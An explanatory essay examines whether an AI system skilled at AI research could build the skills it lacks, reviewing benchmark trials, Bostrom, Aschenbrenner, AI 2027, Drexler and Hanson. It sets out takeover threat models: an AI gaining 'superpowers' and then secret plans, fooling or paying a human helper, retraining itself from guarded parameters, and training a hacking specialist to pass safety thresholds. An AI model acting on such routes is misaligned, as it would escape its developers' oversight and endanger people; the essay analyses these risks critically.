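# AI research skill as a way to build missing skills

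## The claim, and four example skills

AI research skill is the ability to design, run and interpret experiments that improve machine learning systems. Leading AI companies say they are building automated researchers with this ability, as Owen and Bye note in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). A system that surpassed humans at this work might still be poor at many other tasks, such as arguing well or fitting a bolt with a robot arm. One argument is that these gaps would matter little because the system could use its research skill to close them, by training another model for the task, gathering the data needed for training, or building a tool.

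In self-provisioning, a system uses its AI research skill to create a skill it lacks. The system need not be good at a task if it can make something that is. The IBM engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. Similarly, a system with strong AI research skill could build specialist models, each better than the system at one narrow task, and call on them when needed.

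Direct transfer means that competence in one domain appears in another without training for it. Robot control may be a recent example. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training (quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). On RoboDojo, a test in which a model steers a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's claim is about particular tasks and does not rule out training on other robot tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain is direct transfer.

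If a system negotiates badly today, direct transfer has failed for negotiation, but self-provisioning may still succeed because it depends on how well the system can build a negotiator. A system that has never built a working specialist does not support the claim, even if its own skills are broad.

A small case of tool-building also comes from robotics, though people directed it. Researchers at Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra model stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms, and it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. They then added tools, built with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that let the model change movement speeds and send several commands in one response. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that it then succeeded in all 10 attempts, that the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and that the average processing cost of an attempt fell from $164.34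 to $12.72. The model stayed the same, and only its harness changed, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. The trial was small, at twenty attempts, and it falls short of the claim, which would require the system itself to notice that the controls were the bottleneck and decide what to build.

### How a model acquires a skill

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts these values and usually begins with pre-training, in which a program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word). For each prediction, the program computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that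 probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty and goes on to the next batch of text. Nobody picks out individual skills at this stage. The model acquires grammar, some arithmetic and a little chess because each of them helps it predict text.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is further training that teaches the model to perform chosen tasks. Developers often start by collecting demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well, and training the model to predict them, with the same penalty as before. This requires a person or another model that can already do the task.

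Reinforcement learning can work without the examples. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the behaviour behind the higher scores more likely. Suppose a model tries a programming problem ten times and three attempts pass the tests. A simple version scores each attempt 1 or 0, subtracts the average of 0.3, and uses the result as a weight, which is +0.7 for each success and −0.3 for each failure. The update raises the probability of the steps in the successful attempts and lowers that of the steps in the failed ones, in proportion to these weights. If all ten attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that is very weak at a task will therefore struggle to learn it from a pass-or-fail score, so developers have to supply easier versions of the task or give credit for partial success.

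OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to research in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). The balance between the stages has shifted in recent years. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, loosely links this change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, because the timing roughly coincides.

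Training draws on three inputs. Data are the texts, demonstrations or practice tasks the model learns from. Compute is the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of one processor (GPU-hours). The reward signal is a score for how well the model did during training. People also have to decide what to try, set up the runs and read the results, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, lists human labour, data and compute among the inputs to AI research. AI research skill would replace that labour but would not by itself supply data, processors or a trustworthy score. Much of the case for or against self-provisioning depends on whether a system could obtain these for a skill it does not yet have.

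Why a skill lags also matters. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) offers two reasons to expect slower progress in writing than in coding. First, companies put their effort into code because there is more money in it. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, against some 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Second, good writing is hard to define, so developers lack a measure to improve against. A skill that lags because companies have little commercial interest in it looks easy for an AI to build for itself, since it mainly needs effort. But when nobody can say what a good result is, better research skill doesn't remove that difficulty.

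### How uneven current systems are

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

An October round, in which the leading models were slightly older, shows where models fell short. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the output by the rubric it would apply to an employee, on which 100% means that the organisation could hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better at clearly defined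 work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to exercise judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer drew a clean and simple one. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token allowance so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. That is a mistake in experimental design, which is part of the skill that self-provisioning depends on.

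The 65% average needs some care to interpret. It leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The sample is also small, and it comes from a single organisation that set the tasks and judged the results.

Skill is uneven within AI research too. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. Owen and Bye report that when Epoch asked agents to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently devised, the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain. The claim that an AI could build its own missing skills therefore concerns a system much more capable than these agents.

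The remaining gaps can be hard to identify, and an AI has to know which skills it lacks before it can build them. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick defines artificial general intelligence in a deliberately limited way, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets that definition. He asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each version in minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not noticed the problems itself.

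### Four weak domains

A weak domain is one where a system performs worse than its goal requires. Four varied examples are a strategy game with exact rules, robot assembly, persuading people, and long-range strategy in human affairs. They are test cases for an imagined system, and present models are weaker at some than at others. The examples differ in how closely practice can resemble the real task and in how quickly and reliably attempts can be scored.

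A program can contain all the rules of a strategy game, so practicing in software is the same as playing the real game, and every game ends in an indisputable result. Mantell and Stewart report that the best general-purpose models recently went, within six months, from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. Repetition alone helped less when Epoch AI had models play a board game many times. Unlike training, replaying a game doesn't update a model's parameters after each result, and in early experiments the models' scores stayed roughly flat and well below an expert's. Frontier models since GPT-6 Astra have on average played the board game better than the median human.

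Robot assembly, such as fitting a gear onto a shaft, also has a clear result, since the parts either fit together or they don't. Practice is harder to arrange because a simulator only approximates friction, contact and the give of materials. A skill learned there tends to lose some of its quality in the physical world, which engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Grasping is difficult even in a simulator. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released a test in which nine language models controlled a virtual humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. All nine earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, Laurente-Ticong reports, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes in the rack. Every time they managed to shelve a box, they pressed it between the robot's palms without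 using the fingers. On the laundry task, a pass-or-fail reward would have given the models nothing to learn from.

Persuasion aims to change another person's mind. A developer can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation, or count what they donate, but each measurement takes a real person's time, and some people will say they agree to be polite. If another model plays the listener, the persuader learns what moves that model. However good current systems are at persuasion, it is one of the four examples because the practice partner is a human being, whom software can only imitate.

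Long-range strategy in human affairs, such as steering a company or an alliance over many years, offers the least to learn from. Results come late, the same situation never recurs, rivals adapt, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed to see what it contributed. A trial by Mollick shows the problem on a small scale. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of his time. The model screened 22 ideas, settled on a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning, and read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan, though the model estimated its chance of success at only 20% to 40%. He stopped before launch because he worried that customers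 would pay for something poor, so he could judge only the plan. Using such judgments as a reward signal would train a model to write plans that professors find plausible, which may not work.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A bid for power would plainly require persuasion and long-range strategy too. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control against all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly defined the concept in 2014, and also listed the "superpowers" that might help an AI system gain such a lead. The size of the lead needed depends on the time and the rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, because the holder might have to be safe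 from every present and future attack. Superiority in AI research alone might be enough if self-provisioning works before rivals can catch up. Without self-provisioning, a system with only that skill would seem far from such a lead, since it could neither win allies nor outplan determined opponents.

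## The argument, its versions and its critics

The idea that machines could take over improving machines is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first such machine to be "the last invention that man need ever make".

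Good's machine has no weak domains, because it beats people at everything by definition. The argument about missing skills needs a further claim, that a machine skilled at designing AI could gain the other skills it lacked. Bostrom makes that claim in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he warns against picturing an advanced AI as a brilliant but socially inept nerd. He grants that the picture might fit an early system, since a system that improves itself would have to be good at mathematics, programming and computer science, but it need not fit what the system becomes. He argues that with enough skill at improving intelligence, a system could develop whatever mental abilities it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for a reading group on the book, says that strong AI research skills might allow an AI to build its own social skills.

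Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers", which are intelligence amplification (building better AI), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has one of these superpowers only if its skill in that area substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom gives intelligence amplification a special role because a system that had it could use it to acquire the other five. A brilliant strategist with no research skill might also improve, by arranging for human researchers to do the work. But in the takeover that Bostrom sketches, an AI becomes better than its programmers at AI design, uses that ability to acquire the remaining superpowers, and only then makes its secret plans. It therefore doesn't need to start out skilled at persuasion or long-range strategy.

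Bostrom also models the growth with an equation, in which a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the optimization power applied to it (roughly, the amount of skilled design effort) divided by its recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). If all the effort comes from the system itself, in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then dI/dt = I/k, and the solution is I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Intelligence doubles every 0.69k units of time while these assumptions hold, though Bostrom calls constant recalcitrance a rather special case. The equation has a single variable for intelligence, so it doesn't show how a system would gain missing skills such as persuasion and strategy unless they rise automatically with I.

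Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2008 for a fast leap in intelligence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists him and Bostrom on one side of the debate, and Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) on the other. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, which Bostrom retells, a machine with a superhuman grasp of molecular design needs the help of just one person, whom it can pay or fool, to get started in the physical world. Bostrom remarks that people display that sort of persuasion every day. The scenario suggests that a system may need little of a missing skill if its plan relies on its strengths. It would need more skill at persuasion and planning if opponents noticed the plan.

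### "Just AI research"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case more bluntly in 2024. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research", he wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness. He argued that an AI researcher works entirely on a computer, reading the literature, thinking of an idea, coding an experiment, interpreting the result and starting again. Unlike much of biology, the job requires no robot or laboratory. He also noted that several of the past decade's breakthroughs were very simple. The residual connection, for example, amounts to computing f(x) + x where earlier networks computed f(x).

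Once software can do AI research, a company can run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner estimated that the processors available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. Algorithmic progress, which means getting more out of the same amount of compute, had been running at roughly 3.2-fold a year. Ten years at that rate would give a gain of about 100,000-fold, and he thought automated researchers could probably achieve it in less than one year. He compared this gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

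Aschenbrenner calls it conservative to estimate that a millionfold rise in research effort would speed up progress tenfold. He doesn't expect a millionfold speed-up, because the new researchers would have to share the same processors for their experiments, which he considers the most important bottleneck. His friend James Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers add so little to progress at the leading companies, and suggested that they lack compute. Aschenbrenner answered that many academics work on other problems or don't know the methods that companies keep to themselves. He added that automated researchers could save compute by catching bugs before an experiment starts and by predicting some results without running the experiment.

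Late in his argument, Aschenbrenner allows that the first automated researchers may be unable to do some other kinds of work, but he expects automated AI research to remove those limits quickly. His detailed example is robotics. He thinks robot hardware is well on its way to being good enough and that the remaining problem is machine learning. No dataset of robot actions compares with the text on the internet, so developers have to start from models trained on text and images, then add simulation, synthetic data (examples generated by software) and reinforcement learning. He thinks it very likely that millions of automated researchers would find a combination that works, though physical testing and robot manufacturing might add a few years. He also expects superintelligent systems to persuade generals and voters, but he attributes this to their general intelligence and describes no method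 for training the skill.

Much of this argument concerns better training algorithms in general. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the compute would make it easier for a system to train any skill, including negotiation and programming, but it wouldn't help the system judge which of two negotiations had gone better.

### Five premises

Neither Bostrom nor Aschenbrenner breaks the argument into steps for a single missing skill. For any such skill, five things have to be true:

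1. A machine can learn the skill to the level that the system's goal requires.
2. The system can score attempts at the skill, and the score tracks real performance.
3. The system can obtain the data and the compute that the training takes.
4. The system can use the result, which means calling the specialist at the right moment, giving it the information it needs and acting on its output.
5. All this happens soon enough, before the need passes or an opponent closes the gap.

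AI research skill can make training cheaper and faster, and it can supplement scarce data with simulations. It helps much less with scoring performance when the only true measure is a voter's decision or the state of an alliance ten years later.

The premises must also all be true at once. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of obtaining the skill would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% each, it would be 77%. In practice the premises aren't independent, since a reliable score lets a system learn from less data, and cheap training saves time. Still, a goal that requires several missing skills can fail in more ways, unless the system can do without one of them or pay a person to supply it.

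Deep Blue is a favorable example for the argument because chess easily satisfies all five premises. Its engineers had exact rules and an undisputed outcome for every game, and the program's output was a legal move that anyone could play. A specialist in long-range strategy would be harder to use. A system can give a chess program the whole position, but it already needs some strategic sense to decide when to consult a strategy specialist, what to tell it, and whether to trust its advice.

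### Where AI 2027 relies on transfer

AI 2027 is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about an imaginary company whose AI systems come to automate AI research. Its co-author Eli Lifland, interviewed in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), described the central loop: the systems become more capable, which makes them faster at research, which makes them more capable again. The reasoning about individual skills stands in a supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the path into four milestones:

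- A superhuman coder does the coding tasks in AI research as well as the best human coder, and much faster.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, and much faster.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researchers.
- An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's account of the step from coder to researcher is close to self-provisioning, in which an AI uses its research skill to build the skills it lacks. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already has the researcher's skills or nearly does. They give a 55% chance that it lacks them because nothing in its training taught them, and that the company builds new practice environments that do. The remaining 30% covers a scientific obstacle, for example if the training method needs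 more data or a clearer score than is available. In the new environments, a model might have to lead a team of coding agents in replicating a paper, predict an experiment's result before it runs, or name the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months when its training data stop just before them. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that right answers for such tasks seem very hard to get. They reply that the same is true of many coding tasks, such as writing secure code that faithfully matches a scientist's intention, so whatever solved the problem for the coder may solve it again.

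They measure the step from AI research to everything else in units of the jump from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. They estimate that making a system similarly dominant over a whole field, rather than over one company's staff, takes a bit less than one jump. They put extending that dominance from AI research to every cognitive task at about half a jump, because they expect many of the skills of a system extremely good at AI research to transfer to other domains, especially if developers train it in environments meant to teach general skills. The total comes to 1.25 jumps, which they raise to a median of 1.5, with an 80% range from 0.3 to 7.5.

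Half a jump therefore has to cover persuasion, negotiation, long-range strategy and any other mental skill the researcher lacks, mostly through direct transfer. The estimate excludes physical skills because the last milestone covers only cognitive tasks. In the scenario, robots multiply later, once the AI systems have surpassed people in thinking. The wide range is a fair sign that there was little evidence to go on, and a disclaimer added in December 2025 acknowledges that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

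One reader objected that the step from AI research to other domains needed more argument, given its importance, and had found no fuller case for it in other arguments for an imminent intelligence explosion. A respondent from the forecast's side gave two reasons to expect transfer. Long-running work in varied situations requires a kind of agency that should carry over to other fields. And a system with superhuman data efficiency, which learns more than a person from the same examples, could learn a new field's knowledge very quickly. The respondent also admitted that the supplement had not justified the step thoroughly because its authors had not got around to it.

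Lifland recalled in AXRP that when the project's team began writing, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, felt that AI systems were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, meaning tasks that take many steps and a lot of time. If one missing skill holds a system back in every field, fixing it in AI research helps everywhere. Recent models give some reason to doubt that only one skill is missing. In Mollick's trials, Fable 5.2 carried a business plan through a long series of steps, but it didn't notice that the literature course it had built was joyless. Two trials of one model aren't conclusive, but they show that a system may become more persistent without developing better taste.

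Data efficiency is a form of self-provisioning, since the system still has to study the new field, just less. It also does not establish the second premise, because a learner that needs ten examples of good negotiation where others need ten thousand must still know which examples are good.

Transfer could also undermine the argument's starting point, an AI that surpasses people at machine learning research but is poor at much else. Erdil and Barnett, whose objection Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss, argue that AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate it only after most other work. In that case, such an AI would never exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the abilities are broad and would transfer. They still expect AI research to be automated early, because companies have strong incentives to automate it, data are easy to obtain and the work is mental and done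 on a screen. Bostrom raised a similar doubt earlier about a machine brilliant only at engineering, which might need wide understanding just to interpret a request or cope with an unexpected fault. The more AI research draws on general ability, the fewer skills a superhuman researcher would have left to build.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI could automate AI research but doubts that this would produce a single all-capable agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that AI systems are products of a development process and provide services by performing tasks. AI research tasks can be automated piece by piece, so development can speed up without any system rewriting itself. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that this process leads toward services that together cover nearly every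 task, including developing new services. *Comprehensive AI Services* reproduces a definition of his in which agents are one class of product and aren't needed to drive progress.

Suppose a company lacks a good negotiator. In Bostrom's story, an AI agent that negotiates badly builds the skill for itself. In Drexler's, the company orders a negotiation service, and development services collect transcripts, then train, test and deliver a model. Both stories rely on the first three premises, because Drexler's developers still need a learnable skill, a score, data and compute. In his version, though, the skill goes to whoever ordered it, and a rival can place an order too.

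Drexler's arrangement may cost less, because the first training run for a skill is expensive, while running a model that already has the skill is cheap. A later system may therefore do better to delegate than to learn. Capabilities could then grow very fast overall without being concentrated in any one agent. But agents can also be customers of the development service, and if one agent, or the company behind it, controlled the service and kept others from using it, it would be in much the same position that Bostrom describes. Drexler still considers strongly self-modifying agents a concern, though he sees far less reason for anyone to want them. His model is a good reason to think that AI research skill need not produce a single dominant system, provided that access to the development services stays wide.

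### Accumulated content

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the fast leap on other grounds, first in a debate with Yudkowsky and later in "I Still Don't Get Foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of ability). He holds that competence comes mostly from content, meaning everything a mind or program has picked up, and not from architecture, its general design. On this view, a good negotiator differs from a bad one mainly in the thousands of things she has learned about people, prices and contracts. An AI that found a better network design would still have to gather such content one field at a time, while the rest of the world gathered it too.

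Both sides have drawn on human history. Bostrom opens chapter 6 by claiming that people dominate other animals because of a slightly expanded set of mental abilities, so a small change in design can matter enormously. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in the reading group's *Superintelligence 8*, objected that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A member of the group noted that people have become vastly more capable over the past 20,000 years with no matching change in intelligence, and credited culture and accumulated knowledge. That observation fits Hanson's view better than Bostrom's.

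Bostrom has an answer that doesn't depend on design. Much human content is already machine-readable, especially on the internet, and a system that understood it could absorb it quickly. Large language models have since done something close to this by acquiring most of their knowledge from pre-training on text. In some fields, a system can also make its own content. AlphaGo, an example in Situational Awareness, first learned from the best human games of Go, then soon became superhuman by playing against itself.

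Neither route covers everything. A program can't learn to persuade human beings by playing against itself, and no website records how a gear feels as it slides onto a shaft. Hanson's objection is strongest where the content exists only in people's practice or in the physical world, because a system could collect it only as fast as people talk and objects move. The objection is weak for strategy games. Fields such as law and accounting fall in between, because much of their content is written down but practitioners know a good deal more.

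### Inventing an ability one lacks

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, objected in December 2025 that automated researchers are unlikely to discover how to learn as people do if they can't already learn that way. A new employee can pick up a job from instructions, a few examples and some mistakes. Today's models generally need far more practice, and their parameters stay fixed while they work.

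Inventors often lack the skills they build into their inventions, and the engineers of Deep Blue are the standard example. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because those engineers could learn from the failures of earlier versions of the machine. Learning from results is a large part of research, so a system that was bad at it would be a bad researcher, whatever it was trying to invent.

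A better reply is that a system could imitate human learning laboriously, without inventing a new method. It would record what went wrong in a task, write practice problems on that point, train on them and debug the training. Each step takes a fairly narrow skill, and together they would substitute for the missing ability. One defender of this route compares such systems to the human computers of the seventeenth century, who worked out by hand what a better method would do far more efficiently. The process would be wasteful, but software labour is easy to multiply. The system would also have to recognise what went wrong, which is simple when a program crashes and much harder when a customer leaves without saying why.

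Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for the possibility that worries Patel. Their 30% case, the scientific obstacle, includes the possibility that research engineers can manage without data-efficient learning but research scientists can't. They guess that human researchers would need years, but not decades, to overcome this obstacle. They point to the progress of game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a later system that learns from much less play. Games have clear scores, so this progress is more reassuring about data efficiency than about learning in general.

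Patel's objection mainly concerns whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive soon. If one existed, it would either have acquired something like human learning or have shown that research does not require it. In the second case, building each missing skill might still take a training run as large and inefficient as today's, which would make the premises about compute and time less plausible.

### Research as many skills

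Another objection is that "machine learning research" isn't one skill. A critic in an online discussion compared the plan to that of a chess beginner who skips openings and practice games, trains only the general skill of learning chess, and expects to become a grandmaster after an hour of study. A defender replied that the beginner has one goal while AI companies have many. As a made-up example of why this matters, suppose training a skill directly takes 1 unit of effort, and 40 units of research reduce that to 0.2. Training n skills then takes n units directly or 40 + 0.2n units with the research, so the research saves effort once n exceeds 50. For chess alone, the research route would take 40.2 units instead of 1.

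A second reply was that evolution spent far longer shaping the human brain into a general learner than any player spends on chess, and that drilling a much simpler brain on chess would have failed. This supports building general learners, but it gives weaker support to the idea that such a learner would then need only an hour with each new subject.

The same critic argued that only some AI research skills carry over from one field to another. An engineer who can spot an unstable training run, choose sensible settings and avoid known software traps can do so whatever the model is learning. But designing practice tasks in negotiation requires knowing what good negotiation looks like. Noticing that a model has learned a trick that scores well on practice tasks but fails in the real world also requires knowing that part of the real world. The critic doubted that an AI could build a curriculum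 for a field in which neither it nor its trainer had significant experience, and called this a major crux.

The defender's answer was that posing a problem takes less expertise than solving it. A student reading a textbook can notice a confusion before they can resolve it. A system could turn its confusions into practice problems, train on them, understand more, and then pose harder ones. The process works where the system can check its solutions. Software can check a proof or run a program's tests, but nobody can check in that way whether a proposed alliance was wise. In long-range strategy, the sequence of problems might therefore stop early or, worse, continue in a wrong direction. The critic and the defender therefore disagree mainly about the second premise.

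*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a December 2018 essay, makes a related criticism of Bostrom's equation. It identifies three meanings of "intelligence" in his book: the ability to do most of what human minds can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. Exponential growth requires the second meaning, because a collection of separate abilities can't serve as the equation's variable. But the claim that an intelligent machine would be good at building AI depends on the first meaning, the broad collection of abilities. And a machine skilled only at prediction and planning wouldn't necessarily be able to use language well or manipulate people.

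A commenter on the essay replied that an AI could improve on several variables at once, and that a few general habits might improve performance in many fields. He gave the example of Tim Ferriss, a self-help author who has tried to reduce learning to a small set of rules and has done well in several careers. Another reader suspected that the rules were stories successful people tell about themselves, and that their success came mainly from luck and inborn traits. This reader also suspected that many people had followed the same rules and failed, but that nobody hears about them.

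The point about several variables seems right for self-provisioning. A system that builds its missing skills one at a time doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. But its growth would no longer be a simple exponential, because each new specialist, such as a better negotiator, would add its own skill and do little to speed up the next round of AI research. Natural language has also proved less of a barrier than the essay might suggest, since models learned to write fluently by predicting text. As Hanson would expect, this fluency came from its own data, an enormous supply of language, rather than from skill at planning.

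### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which levels of dangerous capability call for stricter safeguards. These frameworks now include a threshold for AI research capability, separate from those for particular harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The main concern is that a model that could do the work of a company's researchers might produce further dangerous abilities faster than the staff could test for them and prepare defences.

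Self-provisioning is a separate reason for such a threshold. Developers test a model's present skills, but a low score on hacking is less reassuring if the model could train a specialist that scores high. The concern would hold even if only one dangerous skill satisfied all five premises. Hacking is a plausible candidate, because a break-in clearly succeeds or fails and a system can set up practice targets in software.

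## Three ways to supply a missing skill

A system can add a skill it lacks in one of three ways. It can retrain itself or a successor, so that the skill is stored in the model's parameters. It can train a separate specialist model and call it when needed. Or it can write ordinary software, including a better harness, without changing any model. Ordering the skill from a development service, as Drexler expects people to do, amounts to calling a specialist that someone else trained.

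### Retraining the system or a successor

To retrain itself, a system needs its own parameters, practice tasks or demonstrations, a way of scoring attempts, and enough compute to train a model of its own size. It trains a copy of itself, tests the copy on the new skill and a range of old ones, and replaces itself with the copy if the results are good. To build a successor, it may start from an untrained network, which takes much more compute. Either way, the result is a single model that can use the skill in any of its work. A system that had learned to negotiate this way could apply the skill while writing an email or planning a project, without consulting anything else.

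The system can do this only if it has access to its own parameters, which companies usually guard. Errors in a training run can also be hard to detect. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a study of AI agents that build training software, points out that testing each part of such software separately cannot show that it is correct, because correctness depends on the whole run. For example, a slightly wrong scaling factor might pass every small test and still produce a worse model after weeks of training.

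Training a new skill can also weaken existing ones, because they all share the same parameters and an update computed from negotiation transcripts includes no penalty for getting worse at chess. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit it by mixing old tasks into the new training, but that protects only the skills they think to include. A model can also become dependent on the software it trained with. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a finding that models fine-tuned on records of work in one harness scored up to 29 percentage points lower in another, while base models varied far less.

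### Training a specialist

A specialist needs the same kinds of input, but only for one task, so the model and the training run can often be much smaller. The result is a second set of parameters and a format for questions and answers. The main model's parameters don't change, so its other skills can't deteriorate.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this route with a simulated four-legged robot. The agent, a program built around a language model, was given a plain-language description of a task and had to write a reward function, the formula that computes the reward signal. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot with that function, and the agent's score depended on how well the robot did. The agent practised only on making the robot walk forward. In the final test, without further practice, it had to write a reward function that would make the robot raise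 its torso as high as possible. The best way to do that is to jump, but a poor reward function only gets the robot to stand tall.

The starting agent usually wrote formulas that failed to run or taught the robot nothing useful, and scored 0.060. After 100 rounds in which the program rewrote its own code, the best agents reached a median of 0.372 over five runs, and their robots almost always jumped. Rewarding the robot directly for the measured quantity gave 0.348. The agent cannot jump, so this is a real but small example of building a specialist. However, people supplied the simulator, the training algorithm and the measure of success, and the robot ran only in simulation.

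A specialist tends to fail on tasks outside its training. The reward formulas used to train the robot to walk did not make it jump, and a negotiator trained on used-car sales might do badly in a merger. The main system may also be unable to use a good specialist well.

### Writing software

For some tasks, nobody needs to train anything. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a trial in which Astra could write and run its own code while it played. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat, for the routes of moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. Astra chose these tools itself, whereas people had decided which tools to add in the robot trial at Robocurve. ARC Prize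 treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no such help.

Software can also change the surroundings so that a task demands less skill. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) calls this enveloping. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates in a closed box with jets of water, so it needs none of the dexterity of a person at a sink. The paper also describes a team at OpenAI whose agents produced about a million lines of code for a product, with none written by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agents' surroundings lacked the tools and internal structure they needed.

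Writing a program for a skill requires someone to state the rules, or at least the steps. A program can record every offer in a negotiation, work out what each package is worth and look up old contracts, but nobody knows how to write a rule for telling whether the other side is bluffing.

### One model in two harnesses

A harness can make a large difference to how skilled a model appears. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran it on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter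 harness, at about $19,000. The model's parameters were the same in both. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above its best Standard result at maximum effort.

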